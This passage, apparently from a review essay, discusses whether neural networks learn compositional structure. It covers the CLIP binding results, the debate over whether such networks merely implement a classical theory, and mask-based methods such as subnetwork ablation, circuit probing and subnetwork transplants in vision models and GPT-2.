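Later work supports that reading. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) gives its finding in the title: CLIP behaves like a bag of words, an unordered collection of concepts, when it compares images with text, but not within images or text alone. *How can embedding models bind concepts?* (2026) likewise finds that probes can recover the objects from image vectors and text vectors separately. According to its analysis, the vector for a scene is roughly a sum of vectors for whole objects:

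$$v \approx o(red, cube) + o(blue, sphere)$$

*o* does more than add a colour to a shape, so the result is not an unordered collection and the objects remain recoverable. However, the function CLIP uses to combine concepts is highly complex, which could plausibly cause the image and text sides to encode "red cube" in ways that don't match.

The original failure therefore looks more like an inability to use information when matching pictures to captions than a lack of that information. Fine-tuned BERT similarly failed to use information that probes could find in it. CLIP still doesn't meet the standard for compositionality, which requires the binding to affect its answers. Lewis and colleagues tested only CLIP and warn that newer encoders may do better. They also mention a study in which Imagen, a text-to-image model, sometimes did better than CLIP on a similar task.

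### Is a network that passes only an implementation?

Even if a network passed all of these tests, including binding, Fodor and Pylyshyn's 1988 answer would still apply: the network merely implements a Classical machine, so psychologists can ignore it.

In *Multiple Realizability and the Rise of Deep Learning*, McGrath and Russin (2024) argue that if a language model produces good sentences because it has learned syntactic structure, its success supports theories of syntax instead of making them obsolete. Many connectionists of the 1980s wanted to replace ideas such as syntactic structure altogether, and the success of recent models has prompted similar calls. McGrath and Russin cite edge probing work on BERT as a hint that language models may have learned such structure.

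They reject the conclusion that psychologists can ignore the network. That conclusion relies on multiple realizability, the idea that different physical systems can have the same mental states. Multiple realizability implies that a mental state isn't identical to any one kind of physical state, but it doesn't imply that studying a physical system can teach us nothing about the mind.

They illustrate this with chess, which people can play with plastic pieces, on a computer, or with coconuts on a beach. No physical property makes something a pawn, but someone trying to work out the rules by watching would learn a lot from seeing that all the pieces in the front row have the same size and shape. The physical details of a chess set seem irrelevant only because we already know the rules, and psychologists don't already know the rules of the mind.

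The analogy is weak in one respect, because everyone agrees that the people on the beach are playing chess, but whether a network is playing the same game as a human mind is part of the dispute. If the network were playing draughts, the details of its pieces would be misleading evidence about chess. Tests like those of Lovering and Pavlick are useful because they check for a shared structure before anyone draws lessons from the network.

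McGrath and Russin also accuse Fodor and Pylyshyn of using "implementation" in two senses. In the strict sense, the theory specifies every step in advance and the hardware carries it out exactly, so we can't learn anything about the theory from the hardware. But psychologists have no such specification for compositionality or a language of thought. A network can implement these only in a looser sense, and it may differ from the theory in informative ways. Studying the network might reveal, for instance, what kind of compositionality is involved, or whether a learner needs built-in biases to acquire it.

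Smolensky and the philosopher Raphaël Millière would say that a network that differs from the classical theory in these ways is a different account of cognition, not an implementation of the old one. McGrath and Russin see no harm in using "implementation" more broadly, provided nobody uses it to dismiss the network. The disagreement matters for explaining human behaviour, even though it sounds largely verbal. A classical theory says that a concept stays the same whatever role it fills. Pavlick notes that people's inferences are highly sensitive to what they are reasoning about, which is a problem for that assumption. If a network's concept of John changed slightly with his role, and this led to the same errors that people make, that change would be the part of the network that explained human behaviour, so it would be odd to call it an implementation detail.

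Pavlick considers the whole argument a distraction for now. The first thing to find out is whether networks learn symbol-like structure at all. If they do, and the symbolic theory and the network make the same predictions about people, she thinks the argument is moot. If the predictions differ, experiments on people can decide between them. A follower of Fodor would probably not agree that matching predictions make the argument moot, and would say that the symbolic theory had been right all along and the network had added nothing. But that dispute is about credit and wouldn't change which experiments are worth running.

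Test scores alone don't settle that first question, so she wants the debate to focus on competence, a model's underlying ability. That means finding out how the model works inside. This is a higher standard than psychologists apply to people, whose brains they can't inspect in such detail, but she argues that a model nobody understands does little to explain the mind. In 2023 she thought there was not yet enough evidence that networks could bind variables or reason logically, partly because researchers had only recently started looking.

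### What psychologists could learn

*How Can Deep Neural Networks Inform Theory in Psychological Science?* (McGrath, Russin and colleagues, 2024), which Pavlick and Feiman co-wrote, applies this reasoning to psychologists' reactions to neural networks. It reviews evidence that the insides of a network sometimes correspond to something in psychological theory. If so, two opposite conclusions don't follow. Enthusiasts say that networks succeed without anything resembling psychological constructs, so psychology needs a new paradigm. Sceptics say that nobody can interpret networks in psychological terms, so their success is irrelevant. Both assume that there is no such correspondence.

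Showing that a network has parts psychologists would recognise does not show that people think that way. The unit tests, for example, started from a theory of human concepts and checked whether networks fit it. Even a perfect result would have shown only that training can produce such concepts, not that people have them.

Jeffrey Bowers, a psychologist at the University of Bristol, is among the critics who doubt that current networks explain much about human cognition. Bowers, Puebla and colleagues (2022) dispute the common claim that deep networks are the best models of human vision. That claim rests largely on how well networks predict human data, and a model can predict well for the wrong reasons. They want models that explain the results of controlled experiments, where researchers change one factor at a time to test a hypothesis, and they say networks account poorly for many of the results.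 In a later reply to commentators, they say researchers also make unjustified comparisons between networks and people in other areas of cognition, and they blame some of these on hype.

Some of those commentators defend networks. *Deep neural networks are not a single hypothesis* (2023) argues that the failure of one network counts against that network and helps researchers build a better one. This is a reasonable description of research, but a programme that can always replace a failed model is hard to refute. Yovel and Abudarham (2023), in *Why psychologists should embrace rather than abandon DNNs*, think networks are valuable because, unlike earlier handcrafted models, they form complex, high-level representations that psychologists can study for clues about human vision.

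The Brown experiments, which Bowers was not writing about, change one factor at a time and don't rely on predicting human data, but they make these changes only for networks. In the one direct comparison with people, on the 18 made-up names, the networks were far more accurate than the participants. Lovering and Pavlick mention in a footnote that early layers of the networks made some of the same mistakes as people, such as confusing fuzzy ovals with polygons. An experiment designed around those shared mistakes would come closer to what Bowers is asking for.

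## 2023: Masking and ablating subnetworks to test for structural compositionality

Lovering and Pavlick's unit tests on trained networks could not show whether a network's representations of the parts cause its behavior. In *Break It Down* (2023), Lepori, Serre and Pavlick trained networks on tasks that combine two simple rules, searched for the weights that handled each rule, and deleted those weights to see what the networks could still do.

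A network with structural compositionality would carry out each rule in a separate part of its weights, while a network that matched new inputs to templates from training could give the same answers without splitting up the task.

### Base models, subnetworks and ablated models

A subroutine, in this work, is a yes-or-no rule about an input, such as whether one shape is inside another. A compositional rule *C* holds when two subroutines both hold:

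$$C = SR_1 \wedge SR_2$$

The researchers train a network, the base model, on a task defined by *C*, without separate labels for the two subroutines.

Let θ be the list of the base model's weights, and let $m_i$ be a list of the same length that contains only 0s and 1s. This list is a binary mask. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry, written ⊙, keeps some weights and sets the others to zero. The subnetwork for subroutine *i* and the ablated model are then

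$$Sub_i(x) = M(x;\ \theta \odot m_i), \qquad Ablated_i(x) = M(x;\ \theta \odot (1 - m_i))$$

where *M* is the network and *x* the input. Suppose a network had just three weights, 0.8, −1.2 and 0.5, and the mask was (1, 0, 1). The subnetwork would have the weights 0.8, 0 and 0.5, and the ablated model would have 0, −1.2 and 0. The ablated model is what remains of the network after someone cuts the subnetwork out.

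### How the search for a mask works

Even a network with 100 weights has about 10³⁰ possible masks, too many to try. Gradient descent, the usual way to train a network, can't search for a mask directly either, because it makes small adjustments and each mask entry must be either 0 or 1.

The Brown group used continuous sparsification, a method that Savarese, Silva and Maire (2019), in *Winning the Lottery with Continuous Sparsification*, developed for making networks smaller. It gives each weight an adjustable number $s_j$ and replaces the binary mask with a soft one:

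$$\sigma(\beta s_j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta s_j}}$$

This value lies between 0 and 1, and the temperature β controls how sharply it changes with $s_j$. When β is 1, an $s_j$ of 0.5 gives a mask value of 0.62 and an $s_j$ of −0.5 gives 0.38, so both weights stay partly in the network. When β is 10, the values are 0.993 and 0.007. Training starts with β at 1 and raises it exponentially, so mask values can be intermediate at first but end up close to 0 or 1. If β were high from the start, small changes in $s_j$ would hardly affect the mask, and gradient descent would have only small gradients to follow.

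The base model's weights stay fixed while the method adjusts *s* to minimise

$$L\big(\theta \odot \sigma(\beta s)\big) + \lambda \sum_j \sigma(\beta s_j)$$

*L* is the error on a task that requires only one subroutine. The other term penalises every weight the mask keeps, with λ setting the size of the penalty, so the mask tends to remove weights that contribute little to the subroutine. After training, the mask entry is 1 if $s_j$ is positive and 0 otherwise.

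The penalty also matters for the ablation, because a mask that kept nearly every weight might do very well on its subroutine, but removing that subnetwork would destroy the whole network and reveal nothing. The final rounding matters because a fractional mask can change the weights' relative sizes, which amounts to retraining the network instead of finding something already in it. The Brown researchers froze the weights for the same reason, whereas Savarese and colleagues trained the weights and mask together.

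Most earlier methods drew a new random mask each time an input passed through the network and adjusted the probability of keeping each weight. Savarese and colleagues argue that this makes the output fluctuate during training, and that the fixed mask used afterwards may behave differently from the random ones. Their method uses a mask with no randomness. Lepori, Pavlick and Serre (2023) later released *NeuroSurgeon*, software for this kind of search in several common models, including GPT-2, BERT and vision transformers. It can mask whole neurons as well as single weights.

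### Inside-Contact, step by step

Each example in the Inside-Contact task has four images, each with two shapes. In three of the images, one shape is inside the other and touches it. In the fourth, the shapes don't touch, neither is inside the other, or both. To find the odd one out, the network turns each image into a vector and picks the image whose vector is least similar to the others. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

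Once a base model has learned this, the researchers freeze it and train a mask for Inside on a new odd-one-out task. In three of the images, one shape is inside the other, and in the fourth it is not. Whether the shapes touch doesn't matter. They train a separate mask for Contact on a task where the shapes touch in three images but not in the fourth, and whether one is inside the other doesn't matter.

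They then test the Inside subnetwork on examples from the original task, which they sort by what is wrong with the odd image. In the target test, its shapes touch but neither is inside the other, so a network has to use Inside to find it. In the other test, one shape is inside but doesn't touch, so a network has to use Contact. The measure is the difference in accuracy:

$$d = acc_{target} - acc_{other}$$

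The accuracies in this table are invented, to show what two imaginary networks would do.

| Imaginary network | Inside subnetwork: target, other | *d* | After ablation: target, other | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate parts | 0.90, 0.30 | +0.60 | 0.35, 0.85 | −0.50 |
| Entangled | 0.88, 0.84 | +0.04 | 0.27, 0.26 | +0.01 |

In the network with separate parts, the Inside subnetwork is near chance on examples that need Contact because it can't distinguish the four images. With that subnetwork ablated, the network can still find an image whose shapes don't touch, but it has mostly lost the ability to find one where neither shape is inside the other. In the entangled network, the same weights handle Inside and Contact, so the subnetwork can do both tasks and ablating it removes both abilities.

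A positive difference for the subnetwork shows that some of the weights can compute Inside without computing Contact, but not that the base model relies on those weights. The negative difference after ablation shows that it does, because removing those weights is the only change to the network. If ablating the Contact subnetwork also impairs Contact more than Inside, the two results form a double dissociation. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, describe this as neuroscience's gold standard for showing that two functions rely on separable machinery.

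The accuracies after ablation matter as well as their difference, *d*. Accuracies of 0.75 and 0.95 give *d* = −0.20, and so do accuracies of 0.25 and 0.45. The network keeps most of both abilities in the first case, but in the second it has lost Inside completely and much of Contact, so the second case is poor evidence that the rest of the network can work without the ablated part.

### Which networks had separable parts

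The researchers tested two convolutional networks, ResNet50 and Wide ResNet50, on three visual rules. The rules paired Inside with Number, Contact with Number, and Inside with Contact, where Number concerns how many shapes there are. For language, they used BERT-Small, a smaller version of BERT. They trained three base models with different random seeds for each combination of network and task.

The language tasks also asked for the odd one out of four, but with sentences. They covered two kinds of grammatical agreement, between a subject and its verb and between a word such as "himself" and the noun it refers back to. For subjects and verbs, one subroutine checks whether the subject is singular and the other checks whether the verb is singular. The rule requires both to be singular, which is slightly different from agreement, because a sentence with a plural subject and a plural verb is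 grammatical but breaks the rule. The task tests whether a network tracks the grammatical number of each word separately, which a system that handles agreement compositionally would need to do.

A vision transformer failed to learn the visual tasks, so there was no trained solution to analyze. Most of the other models learned their tasks well, though one ResNet50 model reached only 75.9% on Inside-Contact.

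The subnetworks generally did better on their own subroutine than on the other one, and ablating them often reversed the difference. *Break It Down* concludes that networks often solve subroutines in modular subnetworks, and that one can be removed while the others keep working. Networks may therefore be able to learn compositionality without specialised symbolic mechanisms. This bears on Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge because it suggests that ordinary training can sometimes produce separate parts that affect behaviour, even though the design doesn't require them.

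The evidence was uneven. In the ResNet50 models trained on Number-Contact, ablation suggested a small, separate subnetwork for Contact, while Number seemed to be spread more widely through the network. This result doesn't fit a yes-or-no view of compositionality well, because a network has split the task only partly if removing one part spares the other rule but the reverse isn't true. The definition therefore refers to the extent to which a network splits the task.

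BERT-Small models that started from pretrained weights had a more consistently compositional structure than those that learned the agreement tasks from scratch, but pretraining didn't clearly benefit ResNet50. One possible reason is that ordinary text requires a model to track a subject's number in many contexts, because verbs, pronouns and determiners can all depend on it. That would favour representing number once, separately from any particular verb. Pretraining on images may not similarly favour separating Inside from Contact. The experiment doesn't test this explanation, and the two kinds of pretraining differ in too many ways for a fair comparison of language with vision.

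Each condition has only three models, so a single unusual one can change the overall result. The researchers also chose the mask-training settings that gave the best ablation score. This is reasonable if the aim is to find separable parts where they exist, since a badly tuned search could miss them, but it also favours the pattern they were looking for. The results therefore need to be compared with those from an untrained network.

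### Working subnetworks in networks that learned nothing

Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019), in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, showed why this comparison is necessary. They gave every weight in an untrained network a score, kept only the weights with the highest scores in each layer, and adjusted the scores while leaving the weights at their random starting values. In a Wide ResNet50, they found a subnetwork that had fewer weights than a trained ResNet-34 but classified ImageNet photographs as well.

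They explain this by the sheer number of subnetworks. Let *q* be the tiny probability that one particular subnetwork happens to have weights close enough to those of a good network. If there are *S* subnetworks, the probability that none of them is good enough is effectively

$$(1 - q)^S$$

If *q* is one in a billion and *S* is ten billion, the formula gives about 0.00005. This is approximate because the formula treats the subnetworks as independent, although they share weights. ResNet50 has roughly 25 million weights, so the number of possible masks has more than seven million digits.

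Masking random weights can also produce a network that translates text. In *What's Hidden in a One-layer Randomly Weighted Transformer?*, Shen, Yao and colleagues (2021) applied different masks to a single layer of random weights to build a deeper network. With fixed word vectors from a pretrained model, this network reached 98% of a small trained transformer's score on one translation benchmark.

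Learning a mask can therefore amount to learning the task, a weakness masks share with powerful probes. Suppose someone trained an Inside mask on a network with random weights. The subnetwork might score 0.80 on the target test and 0.30 on the other (again, invented numbers) and look highly specialised. But the full network would still perform at chance, because it never learned the task.

Ablation is much better evidence because a random network has no Contact ability to keep. If it loses its Inside subnetwork, the remaining weights should still be at chance on both tests, so the difference should be about zero. A trained network that stays good at Contact after losing Inside must have learned something that the mask didn't supply.

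Lepori and colleagues also ran their procedure on random networks as a control. They could not distinguish trained models from random ones in three cases: both subroutines of Inside-Contact, and the Number subroutine of Number-Contact. The failure for Number fits the other evidence that the networks had spread that subroutine out. The failures for Inside-Contact are more disappointing because the paper uses that task to explain its method. Inside-Number was the only one of the three visual rules with no such failure, so the evidence from vision is narrower than the general conclusion suggests.

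A failure on this control means the evidence for separate parts is no stronger than a network without any learned structure would give, though the trained network may still have such parts.

### Separate parts that the network does not reuse

Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber had already used learned masks in *Are Neural Nets Modular?* (2020), with a more pessimistic result. They found a good deal of specialisation, where a network uses different weights for different functions, but very little reuse, where it uses the same weights whenever it needs the same function again.

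To test specialisation, the researchers trained networks to add or multiply two numbers, with an extra input that specified the operation. Answers were modulo 100, so only the last two digits counted. Masks for the two operations overlapped less in the middle layers than near the input and output, and multiplication used 3.8 times as many weights as addition. A simple feed-forward network that kept only its addition weights tended to add even when the extra input specified multiplication.

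To test reuse, they gave networks four numbers, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, and asked for *a* + *b* and *c* + *d*. A network needs only one adder for this if it can send both pairs to that adder. They tested a feed-forward network and an LSTM, which has a memory and works in steps. To let the feed-forward network use the same adder for both sums, they gave it one pair at a time.

| Network | Accuracy on *a* + *b* without its weights | Accuracy on *c* + *d* without the weights for *a* + *b* |
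|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward | 20% | 94% |
| LSTM | 2% | 100% |

The networks had evidently learned to add twice, in two places. By the standard of the Brown experiments this would be an excellent result, since deleting one part destroys one ability and hardly affects the other. But nobody would design a calculator this way, and Fodor and Pylyshyn wouldn't accept it as an account of thought. If a mind had one concept of rabbits for the subjects of sentences and another for the objects, its parts would be separable, but they wouldn't explain systematicity.

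Csordás and colleagues suggest that reuse is rare because it is hard for a network to send information to the right place without also changing its format. To share an adder, the network has to bring both pairs to the same weights in the same form and then send the answers to different outputs, so learning addition a second time may be easier. Transformers might have an advantage because attention heads move information between positions and each layer applies the same weights at every position.

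A test with SCAN, an artificial language of commands, gives some reason for doubt. A network has to translate commands such as "jump twice" into a sequence of actions. Csordás and colleagues first trained a transformer and an LSTM on every kind of command. They then trained masks on restricted sets of commands, one of which included "jump" only on its own but had many combinations of other verbs. A network with a general rule for "twice" should still have been able to apply it to "jump" after masking. But accuracy on the missing combinations fell sharply for both networks. In the LSTM, the mask had removed almost half of the final-layer weights for producing the jump action.

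They conclude that the network had learned patterns for particular combinations instead of reusable rules. This is plausible, but the penalty on weights makes the test hard to pass. Even a network with one general rule for "twice" needs some weights that connect "jump" to the rule. If the restricted examples never use those weights, the penalty will tend to make the mask delete them.

In another experiment, they found weights in image classifiers that mattered for only one category. When they removed the weights for airplanes, accuracy on other images barely changed, and the network often mistook airplanes for birds or ships, which also tend to have blue backgrounds. But these weights could just as well belong to an airplane template. Separable weights are evidence of compositionality only if they handle parts of a larger task, such as Inside and Contact.

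The Brown study goes further than the arithmetic tests in one respect. The earlier networks received an instruction to add or multiply, so they needed only one operation at a time. An Inside-Contact network has to discover both rules without instruction and apply them to the same pictures. Contact appears in two of the three visual rules, but the study doesn't test reuse, because separate networks learned those rules and could not have shared anything. A natural next experiment would be to train a single network on all three rules.

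### Structure that a mask cannot find

Lepori and colleagues acknowledge that a search like this can only find subroutines that researchers specify in advance, and they suggest that future methods might discover subnetworks without such a list. If a network solved Inside-Contact by splitting it into different subroutines, the test would count it as entangled even though it was compositional. The test could also find a subroutine that isn't there. Two shapes usually cover less of an image when one is inside the other than when they are side by side, so unless the images controlled for this, a subnetwork that measured only the covered area could pass for one that detects Inside.

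Masks also depend on how a network arranges its information. Suppose two neurons have activations $h_1$ and $h_2$, and the network stores Inside and Contact as

$$inside = \frac{h_1 + h_2}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad contact = \frac{h_1 - h_2}{\sqrt{2}}$$

The two values are independent, but deleting either neuron damages both. This resembles Smolensky's tensor products, where no single unit stands for John. Masking weights is more flexible than deleting neurons, because a later part of the network can read Inside from this pair of neurons with one set of weights and Contact with another. Csordás and colleagues masked weights for this reason, and they compare neurons to wires that different computations can share. But if the next layer also stores the two values in a mixed form, a single weight can contribute to both, and no binary mask will separate them.

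Saha and colleagues address this by rotating or otherwise transforming the activations before ablating anything. They trained recurrent networks on 11 simple cognitive tasks. In one, the network responds in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and in another it reports which of two stimuli is stronger. For networks with one common type of neuron, deleting neurons gave a double dissociation score of 0.00 on this pair of tasks. Allowing a rotation raised the score to 0.37, and a more general linear transformation raised it to 0.47. An experimenter who ablated only neurons would have concluded that these networks had no separate parts.

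A more flexible transformation of the activations can more easily fit the pattern one hopes to find, although Saha and colleagues test their transformations on new data. Their evidence for pretrained vision and language models is also less direct, because they mainly check whether similar images or sentences end up close together in the right part of the transformed space. Still, their results for recurrent networks are a good reason not to treat an entangled result in *Break It Down* as proof that the network is entangled.

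Setting weights to zero causes a similar uncertainty. It gives later layers unfamiliar inputs, which could damage both subroutines and make separate parts look entangled. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) offers some reassurance about ablation in general. The researchers ablated neurons in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct by setting them to zero, giving them their average value, or giving them their value on a different input. With all three methods, in each of four domains, removing a domain's own neurons lowered accuracy more than removing those of other domains. But this result concerns neurons and broad domains in a much larger model, so it can't show how much damage zeroing weights did in the Brown networks.

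### Separate parts and new combinations

Lepori told the Carney Institute that he wanted to find out whether models can learn representations that might eventually help them with new combinations, but *Break It Down* leaves the connection between structure and generalisation to future work. Its base models were trained on every combination of Inside and Contact, so their accuracy doesn't show whether separate parts would help with a new one.

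A compositional network would also need to combine its parts. *Circuit Compositions* (2024) explores this by merging the masks of two circuits, keeping every component that either mask keeps. A comparable experiment on the Brown networks would merge the masks for Inside and Contact and test whether the merged subnetwork solved the original task. If it didn't, some necessary step, perhaps the one that combines the two answers, would have to lie outside both subnetworks.

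Kumon and Yanaka (2025), in *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization*, cite the Brown results as a reason to look for subnetworks that generalise. They trained a small transformer from scratch to translate English into Japanese, and another to turn English sentences into logical formulas. In training, phrases such as "on the table" described only direct objects, as in "The child gave the pen on the table to Liam". They then tested the models on sentences where such phrases described other parts of the sentence, such as the recipient in "The friend gave the girl in the room a hat".

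A model that does poorly on new sentence types can apparently contain a subnetwork that does well on them. The translation model was 99.9% correct on familiar sentence types and 47.0% correct on the new ones, where a subnetwork reached 91.4%. For logical formulas, the full model was 55.3% correct on the new sentences and a subnetwork was 91.2% correct.

However, the researchers trained the mask on sentences of the new kind, which the full model had never seen, and then tested it on others of the same kind. The mask may therefore have learned some of the missing ability, just as masks can learn tasks in random networks. Kumon and Yanaka reply that masks of this type have little capacity to learn a task on their own. Their harder test gives this some support. When the phrases described the subject, as in "The friend in the room broke a cup", the full models scored almost zero. The best subnetworks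 averaged 57.0% on translation but only 12.4% on logical formulas, so training a mask doesn't guarantee success.

Kumon and Yanaka also tested whether the successful subnetworks used sentence structure. They removed information about phrases, or about grammatical relations between words, from every layer. Accuracy on the first kind of new sentence usually fell to almost zero, which shows that the subnetworks depended on this information. The exception was translation without information about grammatical relations. From this and from more selective removals, they conclude that the subnetworks also used a method that did not depend on syntax, and that the models had acquired it early in training. A subnetwork can therefore generalise well without being fully compositional. A network can also make poor use of a useful subnetwork it contains.

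## 2023 to 2025: Mask-based searches for intermediate variables and doubts about them

In *Break It Down*, the researchers trained each mask on the answers to a subroutine, so the weights it kept had to produce those answers at the network's output. But while producing a word, a language model may compute things that never appear in its output, such as whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. In *Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing*, Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023) adapted masks to search for these "intermediate variables". A researcher using the method has to guess one variable but doesn't need to know the rest of the algorithm.

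### Circuit probing

Circuit probing examines one block of a transformer at a time, either the attention heads of one layer or its feed-forward network. If some neurons in the block compute the subject's grammatical number, the vector they add to the residual stream should point one way for singular subjects and another for plural ones. The block's full output may not show this difference, because other neurons also contribute to it. Lepori and colleagues therefore freeze the model and train a binary mask over the block's neurons, again using continuous sparsification.

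Let $u_i$ be the masked block's output for example *i*, and let $y_i$ be the value of the variable, such as "plural". Training adjusts the mask to increase the average of

$$\frac{\sum_{j \neq i,\ y_j = y_i} e^{\cos(u_i,\, u_j)}}{\sum_{k \neq i} e^{\cos(u_i,\, u_k)}}$$

where the cosine is 1 for two vectors that point the same way. The fraction is large when the outputs most similar to $u_i$ come from examples with the same value. As before, a penalty keeps the circuit small.

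The researchers then test the circuit in two ways. First, they pick one random example for each value of the variable and classify new examples by which of these gives the most similar circuit output. This classifier has no trained weights, so unlike a powerful probe, it can't learn the variable by itself. Second, they delete the circuit from the model and check whether the model's behaviour changes.

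### Two ways to subtract squares

A network could calculate *a*² − *b*² by squaring both numbers and subtracting, or by multiplying their sum and difference, since *a*² − *b*² = (*a* + *b*)(*a* − *b*). Lepori and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on this task with numbers from 0 to 112 and answers modulo 113 (the remainder after division by 113). It was trained on 60% of all pairs and answered all the others correctly. The researchers then searched its attention block for all four possible intermediate variables, *a*², *b*², *a* + *b* and *a* − *b*.

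| Variable | Circuit probing accuracy | Model accuracy without the circuit | Share of weights in the circuit | Success of swapping the variable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a*² | 99% | 0.8% | 53.3% | 98% |
| −*b*² | 99% | 0.9% | 53.5% | 99% |
| *a* + *b* | 1% | 100% | 0% | 1% |
| *a* − *b* | 1% | 100% | 0% | 1% |

The network evidently squares the numbers. For the sum and difference, the mask found nothing worth keeping and the penalty emptied it.

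The last column comes from another method, boundless distributed alignment search. It looks for a part of the activations that holds a variable, replaces that part with its value from another input, and checks whether the answer changes as it should. If the network computes 7² − 3² by squaring each input, replacing 7² with 5² should change the answer from 40 to 25 − 9 = 16.

This is better causal evidence than the ablations, because each circuit contains more than half of the weights and deleting any half might ruin such a small network. The researchers did not delete random sets of weights here for comparison. They found that the trained network learned to compute *a*² faster than a new network did, and *a* + *b* more slowly, which also suggests it had learned to square.

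### Variables that a network doesn't use

Ordinary linear probes led to the same conclusion on that task, but they failed on *a*² + *b*, which does not involve *b*². Linear and nonlinear probes both decoded *b*² with 100% accuracy, because anything that identifies *b* also determines its square. Circuit probing scored 54.9%. A block that only identified *b* would score about 50%, because two numbers usually share each square. For example, 4 and 109 both have the square 16 modulo 113. The classifier has a sample from only one of them, so it will classify the other correctly only if the block gives both a similar output.

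Deleting the supposed *b*² circuit still destroyed the model's performance, which by itself would have implied that the network uses *b*². Lepori and colleagues disregard this result because the circuit had failed the classification test, and they require a circuit to pass both tests. Amnesic probing also wrongly suggested that the network uses *b*², since erasing everything a linear probe could use to find *b*² largely erases *b* as well.

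The same network memorised its training examples long before it could handle new ones, a pattern known as grokking. It became nearly perfect on new pairs by epoch 17,500. Circuit probing's accuracy on *a*² rose gradually and passed 90% before epoch 10,000, so the circuit formed well before test scores reflected it. Linear probes could decode *a*² almost from the start of training, so their results didn't show the circuit forming.

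Another experiment tested reuse, which Csordás and colleagues had found to be rare. One network learned two tasks that both needed the remainder of *a* after division by 29. The first also needed a remainder of *b*, and the second a remainder of *c*. Deleting the circuit for *a* reduced accuracy on both tasks to below 4%, whichever task the researchers had used to find it. Deleting the circuit for *b* left accuracy at 3.2% on the first task and 28.1% on the second. Deleting the circuit for *c* left it at 4.8% on the second task and 48% on the first. This suggests that the network shares the calculation of *a* and keeps the other two partly separate. The separation is far from complete, though, and the researchers had restricted these deletions to the one weight matrix where the circuits for *b* and *c* were mostly distinct.

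### Singular and plural in GPT-2

This was a more realistic use of the method because nobody has a complete algorithm for how GPT-2 predicts words. The variable was whether a noun earlier in the sentence is singular or plural. After "the farmers that the taxi driver admires", the next word should be "are" rather than "is", even though the nearest noun is singular. The researchers also tested reflexive pronouns, such as "themselves" in "the consultants that the parents loved doubted themselves". They counted a prediction as correct if GPT-2 gave the right form a higher score than the wrong one.

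In the smallest GPT-2, both searches led to the attention block in layer 6. Deleting either circuit made the model substantially worse at choosing the right form, even when the mask was trained on sentences with one distracting noun and the model was tested on sentences with two. Deleting the same number of random neurons outside the circuit did no harm. Without the subject-verb circuit, the model's most likely next words after "The surgeons behind the dancer" were still mostly sensible, but "is" ranked above "were". Linear probes could read the noun's number throughout most of the network, so they could not have singled out this layer.

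The circuits for subjects and reflexives shared few neurons, although both deal with the number of an earlier noun. An earlier step, registering whether a noun is singular or plural, looks more reusable. The researchers trained a mask to find the circuit that detects the number of a noun other than the subject, such as "parents" in "the farmer near the parents". Deleting this circuit from the first feed-forward network reduced accuracy on subject-verb agreement nearly to chance. The same neurons therefore seem to register number for both nouns, as one would expect if "plural" is the same constituent wherever it appears. This is partly because the transformer applies the same feed-forward weights at every position.

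In the larger GPT-2 Medium, the search found a similar circuit for reflexives but none for subject-verb agreement. Lepori and colleagues suggest that several blocks may compute the subject's number redundantly. They warn that circuit probing can provide evidence for a computation but can't show that a model lacks one. The method also can't change a variable's value from "singular" to "plural", because nobody knows how the circuits within a block combine to produce its output.

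These experiments used the NeuroSurgeon toolkit, which Lepori, Pavlick and Serre built to work with Hugging Face's library of transformer models. Besides continuous sparsification, it offers a method that samples masks at random during training and a baseline that deletes the smallest weights. It can also map where two subnetworks overlap. In one example, a two-layer transformer learned to add and multiply, and the subnetworks for the two operations overlapped almost completely in the first layer's feed-forward network but very little in the second's.

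### Transplanting a subnetwork

If a subnetwork is a separate part, it should be useful outside the network it came from. In *Instilling Inductive Biases with Subnetworks*, Zhang, Lepori and Pavlick (2023) tested this by moving a subnetwork into a new network before training the new network. They wanted to give it an inductive bias, a preference for one kind of solution over others that fit the data.

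They first trained a transformer on *a* + *ab*, with answers modulo 7, and used a mask γ to find a subnetwork that computed *ab*. They then built a new network with the starting weights

$$\theta = \gamma \odot \theta_{trained} + (1 - \gamma) \odot \theta_{random}$$

and trained it on *a*² + *ab*, keeping the transplanted weights fixed. The training data included 1,000 examples in which *a* and *b* were equal. These can't distinguish *a*² + *ab* from *a*² + *b*² or 2*a*², so the network needed other examples to identify the rule.

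With 1,000 of these extra examples, or 0.1% of all possible pairs, the networks with transplants were nearly perfect, while networks trained from scratch averaged 50.6%. The transplants made up 3% to 8% of the weights in the layers where the researchers searched, yet they worked at least as well as copying the whole trained network. Transplanting the same number of randomly selected trained weights also helped, but networks with these random transplants needed about six times as much data to become perfect.

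For *a*³ + *ab*, a subnetwork that computed *ab* helped much more than one that computed *a*², which the task doesn't need. But the subnetwork for *a*² was less effective than the one for *ab* even on tasks that did need *a*², and the networks that used it never became perfect with the amounts of data tested.

The researchers also tried to make image classifiers rely more on shape and less on texture. They flattened ImageNet photographs by dividing each one into regions and giving every region its average colour. By training masks on the flattened images, they found subnetworks with about 15% of the weights in a ResNet18 and a vision transformer (ViT). They transplanted these subnetworks into new networks, which they then trained on 213,000 ordinary photographs from 16 categories. The last column of the table gives the share of test images that the network classified by shape when each image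 combined one object's shape with another's texture, such as a dog with an elephant's skin.

| Network | Ordinary images | Flattened images | Conflicting images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 with transplant | 80.7% | 55.6% | 27.1% |
| ResNet18 from scratch | 68.9% | 24.7% | 15.9% |
| ResNet18, pretrained | 95.4% | 36.8% | 18.9% |
| ViT with transplant | 83.4% | 66.0% | 20.0% |
| ViT from scratch | 58.4% | 23.4% | 12.1% |
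| ViT, pretrained | 97.1% | 57.3% | 28.5% |

The networks with transplants clearly did better than networks trained from scratch. Zhang and colleagues emphasise that the new networks needed little data compared with the pretrained ones. That comparison is too generous, because the transplanted weights came from networks already trained on 1.28 million images in one case and 14.2 million in the other. The evidence for a shape bias is mixed. Flattened images keep their average colours, so a network could do well on them partly by using colour, and the ViT with a transplant did worse than the pretrained ViT on conflicting images.

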